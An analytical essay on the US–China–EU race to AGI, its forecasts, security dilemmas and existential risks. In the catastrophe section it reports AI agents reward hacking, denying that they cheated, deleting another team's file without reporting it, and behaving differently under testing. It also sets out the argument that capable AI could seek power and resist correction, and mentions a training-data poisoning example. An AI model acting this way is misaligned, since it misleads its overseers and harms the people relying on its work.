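# The race to artificial general intelligence between the United States, China and the EU, and its catastrophic risks

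## What a race to AGI is, and what counts as catastrophe

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contest, partly real and partly presumed, between the United States and China to be first to build AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The European Union has a stake in the outcome, but writers on the race do not usually count it as a contestant. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain an economic and military lead that the others may never close. Critics fear that in the rush, developers could neglect safety, a crisis between nuclear powers could get out of hand, or people could lose control of the AI they build. Analysts still disagree about who is racing at all, partly over facts, but a fair amount of the disagreement arises because they use the same words to mean different things.

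### AGI and superintelligence

AGI usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above fieldmice.

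The first definition leaves open which tasks and which humans. In its 2018 charter OpenAI took AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a test of the labour market. Rendall and colleagues compare AI with the most competent humans. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a well-educated adult instead and turned the comparison into a score. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with nothing at all for storing new long-term memories. (Both models are now well behind the frontier.)

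Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they set out three tiers of evidence, and frontier models already meet the first two, which are ordinary conversation and expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads. Models have not reached the third tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, but few humans have either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of these definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general.

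A race to AGI has no agreed finishing line. A government could wrongly believe that its rival had reached AGI, or fail to notice when it did. Coming second is frightening mostly because an AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers. Such an AI could help to build a better AI, which could help to build a better one still, and the step from AGI to superintelligence might then be short. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply, according to Rendall and colleagues, that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change much.

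Forecasts of when any of this will happen differ by more than twenty years. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years by the time *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a fast takeoff in April 2025. The group behind that scenario, the AI Futures Project, now thinks it was about right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human ones without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress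 about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The group's views do swing, however, and a forecast it published at the end of 2025 put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half.

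The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system was on sale. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) said 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of very roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, and the conditions about price and agreement make the date later. But the AI Futures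 Project's milestone of beating top experts requires at least as much ability, so most of the gap between the forecasts looks like real disagreement.

### Racing, arming and cutting corners

In a race, each side speeds up because it believes that arriving first, or not arriving second, matters greatly. This belief makes a delay more serious than in ordinary competition, where a firm that brings out a phone six months late loses some sales and tries again. Suppose a developer finds a fault that would take three months to repair. In a race, it weighs the harm from the fault against losing for good, rather than against three months of revenue.

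OpenAI's 2018 charter warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In it, the company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 focus less on AGI and more on present-day problems.

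An arms race is narrower, in that rival states build up military power in response to each other. Writers often use the phrase more loosely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) apply it to companies too, and suggest that multinationals might already be in one. But they add that a contest involving a private company could lead to corner-cutting on safety but seems unlikely to lead directly to armed conflict, which is a good reason to keep the terms separate. A race between laboratories need not involve an army, and rival armies that buy AI for drones and targeting may have no interest in AGI.

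The comparison with the nuclear arms race is also limited. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that it is not yet subject to the secrecy and technology controls that apply to nuclear weapons. Two of the dangers they describe are old ones, namely that a rival pulls ahead or that the contest starts a war. The third is that the winner of a race to superintelligence might not control it. This danger has no nuclear precedent, because warheads have no goals of their own.

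A "race to the bottom" is a decline in standards under competition, and it needs no race in the sense above. For example, governments undercut one another's corporate tax rates to attract multinationals, although there is no finish line to reach first. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, worked out a global minimum rate to "put a floor on competition over corporate income tax". Because a common rule like this binds every competitor, nobody loses by keeping to it. With AI, the standards at stake include testing time, security, and limits on what a system may do unsupervised. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to lower these standards, because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They also note that regulation can sometimes contain this pressure within a country, but that doing so is harder between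 sovereign states. Racing need not always lower standards. If generals and customers refused unreliable AI, some of the work of making it safe would also help a developer get ahead.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the study of existential risk in 2002. His definition, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote, is a risk that threatens either to annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks rank highest on both measures, affecting nearly everyone alive and all later generations with what he called crushing severity. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

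Both definitions include outcomes that some people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. People who expect a rival power to use AI to impose such a tyranny can therefore count losing the race as an existential catastrophe, and may accept large risks to avoid it.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could still recover. An example would be a nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild. It is hard to tell in advance whether humanity could recover from a given disaster, because nobody knows how much damage a civilisation can take.

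Bostrom argued that even improbable existential risks deserve serious effort because the loss would be so large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means more than eight million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the coming century much higher, at one in ten.

Another useful term from Ord is "risk factor", which means a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our response to one, without being the catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers. Such a war might well leave humanity's long-term potential intact, but it could push the combatants towards nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it would draw money into inventing worse ones.

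Suppose a war has probability p, and the chance of existential catastrophe is a with the war and b without it. The war then adds p × (a − b) to the total risk, provided that nothing else drives both the war and the catastrophe. With invented numbers, if a war has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 2%, it adds 0.3 percentage points. An AI race might be a risk factor in this sense, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat it as one in their map of causes. AI would carry some danger even if nobody raced (b), so only the increase above that level is attributable to the race.

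### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019, the governance researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a third category, structural risk, to the division of AI dangers into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a fault or oversight leads a system to do unexpected harm. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Structural risk arises when AI "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful".

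Suppose two nuclear powers each automate part of their early-warning systems to keep up with the other. Both systems work as designed and nobody means any harm, yet leaders on both sides now have fewer minutes to judge an alarm. Better engineering would not solve this, nor would keeping the technology from criminals, because the problem is structural and the incentives would have to change. A race to AGI is the same kind of problem. It can also make accidents and misuse more likely, since hurried developers test less and release systems with weaker safeguards against misuse.

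Among possible accidents, AI safety researchers worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It can arise from reinforcement learning, an ordinary training method in which the system attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score only approximates what the developers want, and capable systems find unwanted ways to raise it, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked.

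Current agents still cheat, at very different rates. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated. In one scenario, described in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's figures as 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

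The spread in rates suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating if they work at it. The rates themselves are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's testing but 11% on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Rendall and colleagues also note that frontier models can frequently detect when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, so a low rate may partly be an effect of the testing.

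There is a large gap between a deleted file and the end of human control. The argument connecting them is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to seek power and resist correction, even without malice. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that one can reason usefully about superintelligence when, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That reply seems right, but it does not establish how probable the threat is. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

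### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race that none of them wanted. When one state takes steps for its own safety, its rivals feel less safe and respond in kind, and all of them end up spending more and trusting each other less. This is called the security dilemma. Suppose one country builds a huge data centre to protect its networks against foreign hackers. Its neighbour cannot see what the machines are running, and the same machines could plan attacks, so the neighbour builds a bigger data centre. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

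AI seems well suited to producing it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they have much more trouble judging what a model can do, and even its developers' assessments are often wrong. A government that believes the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest also has little reason to wait for proof of a rival's intentions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that a growing sense of an arms race could discourage international coordination and safety precautions, whatever the rival is doing.

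States have lived through many security dilemmas, and a security dilemma alone is not a catastrophe. Competition over AGI would end in catastrophe only if competitors also cut back on safety work, built dangerous systems before anyone knew how to control them, or frightened a government into starting a war. Which of these steps could turn competition between states into catastrophe, and which can be blocked?

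## Whether the United States, China and the EU are racing to AGI

The United States, China and the EU are racing to AGI only if each of them aims at AGI, believes that getting there first brings a very large prize, and speeds up in response to the others. A country can meet some of these conditions but not others. It might want AGI but see little harm in getting it two years late, or it might spend heavily on AI to keep up with a rival without aiming at AGI. Governments and companies also have to be assessed separately because they often want different things. On the evidence up to December 2026, the big American AI companies meet all three conditions. The US government treats AI as a race but does not consistently aim at AGI, the Chinese government mostly aims at something else, and the EU is not really competing.

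### The United States

The leading American laboratories openly want AGI and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, as the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke point out in The Wire China. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both think a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI before authoritarian states do.

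The companies speed up mostly in response to each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go further and say that the race to AGI is between US companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lends this some support. It repeats a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He wanted billions in government funding to keep pace, and one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

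Still, Chinese competition is real. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model was only slightly less capable than the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Amodei now argues for slowing down, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his view that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

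The government's position is less clear. Under President Biden, key officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how US policy came to combine helping American companies pursue AGI with slowing China down, mainly through export controls on chips. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. This is the clearest official call for a race in the full sense, but the commission only advises Congress. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) described the dominant view in US politics at the time as the more general one that America should keep its technological advantage over China.

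The Trump administration often describes AI development as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Democrats use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 where the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

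It is much less clear that the goal is AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. Under that definition, the contest is for market share, and selling chips to China can count as winning. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

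The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump created in October 2026 has no mandate to build AI far beyond human ability, so its creation does not show that the United States is racing to AGI. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. The force is a task force with 120 days to assess risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role.

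The US government believes there is a large prize to be won and reacts to China, but it has no settled aim of reaching AGI. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because a government that clears obstacles for companies trying to build AGI will speed up AGI, whatever its advisers think of the idea.

### China

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that plan. The current national strategy, AI Plus, launched in August 2025, is about getting AI into factories, services and government. It contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. One target is 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, notes that outsiders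 do not know exactly what the percentage measures.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase may be weaker than it looks in English, since the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gained much more from adopting electricity widely than from being the first to generate it.

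New guidelines from the Party leadership and the State Council in October 2026 continued this approach. VOA counts 19 measures, including wider adoption, technological self-reliance, and monitoring to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The guidelines also call for faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies, which would fit a race. But they discourage speculative or duplicative investment, and a government that feared losing a race would probably tolerate a lot of duplication. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise finds officials focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

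This strategy suits China better than betting everything on ever larger models would, because the country has an ageing population, a huge industrial base, plenty of industrial data and too few advanced chips. Its developers are instead "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and use in physical machines, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that language models lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world.

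Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They limit the claim to what China says and does in public. The claim is also about superintelligence, so it does not rule out a Chinese push towards AGI.

There is evidence of such a push, mostly from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. They have less money than their American rivals. At the time of Transformer's comparison, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But their ambitions are growing. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI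 seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they have the same goal as American laboratories but less reason to fear coming second, because they don't share the belief in superintelligence.

The Chinese state has also done things that look like racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) mentions the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of AI investment, and a Reuters report that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and it is hard to read as a call to race, but it suggests that people close to the leadership now take the idea of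 an intelligence explosion seriously. If the government does too, it has more reason to want to be first.

China could also be running a secret programme, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. A crash programme on the scale Americans have in mind would need an enormous number of chips in a few places, and Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power. That is evidence against a programme of that size, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

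The sceptical sources overlap more than they seem to. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the paper behind Transformer's account, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on him. However, the China specialists whom Transformer interviewed, such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, read the official plans the same way. The Chinese state seems unlikely to be racing to AGI at present, though this judgement is less certain now than it was in 2025.

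### The European Union

European leaders also speak of an AI race. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that the race was far from over, and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of mostly private money. The plan includes €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", computing sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. By October 2025 the EU had picked 19 smaller sites, called AI factories, where start-ups and researchers can use public supercomputers.

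These sums are large for European research policy but small compared with what American companies spend. Unlike those companies, the Commission mainly wants European firms and scientists to have AI they can use without depending on foreigners. It does not expect whoever reaches AGI first to rule the world.

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and compared the talk about it to religion. A funding round in September 2025 valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, about as much as Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

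ASML, the Dutch company that led that round, has a far stronger position. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Every frontier laboratory depends on chips made with these machines, which gives Europe a chokepoint in the supply chain. Europe does not fully control it, because the machines contain American parts and the US government has pressed the Dutch government over where ASML may sell them.

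Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian defence ministry, judges that full self-sufficiency in AI is out of reach for nearly all states, but that open models can keep second-tier states near the frontier. That describes the EU fairly well. It supplies a machine indispensable for making advanced chips, buys a lot of AI, and sets rules through its AI Act, which also binds foreign companies that sell there. Calling this a "three-way race" overstates the EU's part, because it could affect how fast the United States and China go but is not trying to beat them to AGI.

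### How far apart they are

The best public figures on the gap between the United States and China compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than comparing the two countries directly. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, while customers can use a closed model only through services run by its developer or the developer's partners. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best closed models are American.

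In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index of benchmarks and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures depend on the day chosen. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. The average lag is a steadier measure, and according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was around three months in October 2025. Epoch AI put it at four months for January to May 2026.

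The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested slightly older open models and reported a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

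China's best public model must be at least as good as its best open-weight one, so on any given test China's public models can trail America's by at most the open-weight lag. But nobody outside the companies can see their unreleased models. America's true lead is larger than three months if its companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if the reverse is true.

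Benchmarks may also understate how far the followers lag. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, partly because he expected it to do better on tests than in practical work. He also thinks Moonshot trained it in part on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, a technique called distillation. A developer who trains on a rival's outputs can follow closely for years without being able to take the lead. So a lag of three months does not mean that China would reach AGI three months after the United States if it had to work alone.

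The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months, with the task length for closed models doubling every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If progress were twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about 3 times as long. A lead of a few months could therefore matter much more during an intelligence explosion than it does now.

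Mozilla also estimated that the task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If the trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. It would be unwise to rely on this projection, because Epoch's averages moved slightly the other way between late 2025 and spring 2026, and Mozilla advocates for open models.

The short lags affect how much there is to gain from reaching AGI first. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks. If a rival can match each advance within half a year, arriving first brings a temporary advantage, unless the leader can use those months to make it permanent. Most of the disagreement about whether AGI is worth racing for is about whether the leader could do that.

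### Racing against a rival who is not

Two episodes from the last century show that a country can race hard against an opponent who is barely competing.

The American atomic project began out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first. German physicists had started early, but in 1942 the German army concluded that a weapon would come too late to affect the war, and the programme stayed small. The Americans did not know this. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July.

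By the three conditions, this was a race on one side only. The United States and Germany had each wanted a bomb at some point, but only the United States was speeding up because of the other. Its haste was still real. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of the scientists later blamed the lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress, and that the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first test. Fear of Germany cannot explain the decision to accept that risk, because Germany had already surrendered. By then the project had other reasons to hurry, including the war with Japan, rivalry with the Soviet Union and the momentum of an organisation that had spent some $2 billion. If the analogy holds, good evidence that China is not racing would not be enough to slow the American laboratories, because they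 would still be competing with each other.

The "missile gap" was an overestimate of the Soviet missile force. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast from Soviet factory capacity that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, according to Minval Politika. The Soviet Union had only a handful, as satellite photographs confirmed in 1961. The United States still went on to build about a thousand missiles, and the Soviet Union, humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, had built even more by the early 1970s. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one, but it is at least plausible that the mistaken belief in a gap helped cause the arms race.

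The Air Force mistook capacity for intention, and people who infer from China's engineers and power stations that it is racing to AGI may be making the same mistake. The AI question is harder to settle, because no satellite photograph could show whether China is racing.

### A fiction that could come true

In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US–China contest for world dominance "a fiction" that was wholly untrue at the start and is still untrue in important ways. He argues that a race needs more than one participant, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who promote it stand to gain from it through investments, looser regulation or government contracts.

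The last point is weaker than the rest. People with a financial interest in a claim can still be right, and some of those who warn about China, including many who worry about AI safety, would hold the same view if they earned nothing from it. "Fiction" is also too strong a word if it suggests that there is no competition. American companies are competing with each other, Chinese companies are a few months behind them, and the two states are rivals in chips, trade and military technology. But there is no good evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI first and use it to dominate the world.

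Describing AI development as a race could help create one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) already treated the rhetoric of a race as a source of risk. A series of Cambridge essays, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, similarly argues that the phrase "arms race" can narrow political choices whether or not it is accurate.

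Believing that China is racing could create a security dilemma. If American leaders respond to that belief by removing restraints at home and cutting off China's supply of chips, Chinese leaders may decide to hurry. There are small signs of such a reaction. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the United States released its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

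Better information might interrupt this cycle, but probably not by itself. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She points out that Chinese models have always trailed on the general benchmarks, yet Americans keep finding new areas in which China might be winning, such as energy or robots. Whether an American laboratory spends three more months on testing depends on whether its leaders and its government believe in the race. Even if only one country believes it is racing, that belief could lead it to take risks that affect everyone.

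## The race as a risk factor in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's causal map

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen published a map of the ways AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, in which relations between states play the largest part. They argue that AI can be an existential danger without ever reaching AGI. Systems that already exist, or that developers have a clear path to building, could act as a risk factor by making a nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, or by weakening our response to one.

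Most earlier writing on existential risk from AI was about how to control a hypothetical AGI. Other researchers studied harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance, and rarely mentioned extinction. The map was an attempt to connect these two lines of research.

The map starts on the left with current and near-term AI, which affects cybersecurity, social media, and the relations of states with each other, with corporations and with their own citizens. It ends on the right with six sources of existential risk: misaligned AGI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, and a repressive regime that nobody can overthrow. Two general factors in between, diverted resources and compromised political decision-making, could leave humanity less able to deal with all sorts of dangers.

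### The paths from rivalry to catastrophe

Two arrows on the map lead from an AI arms race, one of them to misaligned AGI. Developers in a hurry have reason to cut corners on safety, and if they are still doing so when they build an AGI, deploying it could be catastrophic. This is the only path from rivalry between states that requires AGI, so the claim that rivalry is dangerous even without AGI depends on the other paths.

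The second arrow goes to diverted resources. A government has a limited supply of money, scientists, diplomats and capable officials, and an arms race could take up much of that supply. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen compare this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when some writers warned that it was drawing attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

Money may be the smaller part of the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, had an annual budget of only $1.4 million, which Ord pointed out was less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Governments could afford that even during an arms race, but they would find it harder to spare senior people's attention or to work on disease control with a rival they distrusted.

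The remaining arrows run through a war between great powers. If an AI arms race between two nuclear states became military and escalated out of control, a first strike would become more likely. That strike could lead to extinction through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. Rivalry could also push states to develop biological weapons, and perhaps to use them.

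On the map, no arrow leads from cybersecurity to any source of risk. It acts only by changing relations between states, for example if AI makes networks easier to attack than to defend. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen lean towards the view that it will, though they call the question disputed. Defenders who rely on machine learning also give attackers a new target. In an example the paper cites, adding 8% of faulty data to the training data of a system that recommended drug doses changed the dose by more than 75% for half the patients.

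This treatment of cybersecurity now looks too narrow. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) suggests that AI-enabled cyberattacks could make it harder to control the knowledge needed to build new weapons. If those weapons were biological, such attacks could lead to catastrophe even if states were on good terms.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen conclude that tension between states bears on five of the six sources of risk. They do not list the five, but the map suggests this reading:

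| Source of risk | How tension between states reaches it |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AGI | An arms race leads developers to cut corners on safety |
| Nuclear weapons | A great power war leads to their use |
| Biological threats | War or rivalry leads states to develop or use biological weapons |
| Environmental damage | An arms race diverts resources from preventing it |
| Natural disasters | An arms race diverts resources from preparing for them |
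| Permanent repressive regime | No path on the map, which connects it only to surveillance of citizens |

The last row is surprising, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention elsewhere the belief that Chinese leadership in AI would produce a dystopia, and they accept that some such dystopias would count as existential catastrophes. That would be a path from rivalry to permanent tyranny. A race could also lead to permanent tyranny on the winning side, if a government used the emergency to justify watching its own citizens. Including either path would bring the count to six out of six.

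### Why belief in a race is a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen base their warning about the mere sense of an arms race on "Easternisation", the idea that global power is shifting towards Asia. People who think this shift is bad in itself will count it as a risk factor, but alarm about the shift is also a risk factor, even if it is unjustified, because it can make rivals less cooperative and less careful and push them to invest in autonomous weapons.

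Belfield and Ruhl (2022) similarly argue, in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, that mistaken fears about foreign technology have historically led the United States to rush into military technology it did not necessarily need. They call this "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up poorly matched to a state's actual security situation. The American response to the supposed missile gap fits that description well.

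However, the map has a single box for relations between states and none for belief, so it doesn't distinguish a real race from an imagined one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did distinguish them, which seems better because the remedies differ. Calmer speeches and better intelligence might help with an imagined race but would do much less about a real one. When Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to avoid provoking a race, they assume that China is not already committed to one.

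### Putting numbers on a path

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities. To see what the map would need before it could yield an estimate, take the path that leads from an arms race through diverted resources to a pandemic. The following numbers are all invented, and they cover a period of twenty years:

- The chance of an AI arms race between the United States and China is 50%.
- If there is one, the chance that it seriously weakens defences against disease that would otherwise have held up is 40%.
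- The chance of an extremely dangerous pandemic is 5%, with or without a race.
- If that pandemic comes, the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe is 4% with weakened defences and 2% without.

Along this path, the race adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000.

That is the contribution of the race. The contribution of AI may be smaller, because without AI the two countries might have fallen into another arms race that was just as distracting. If the chance of that was 30%, AI would account for only 20 of the 50 percentage points in the first step, and would add one chance in 12,500.

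The result is also very sensitive to error. If the true value of each of the four factors could be half or double the estimate, the race might add anything from about one chance in 80,000 to one in 300.

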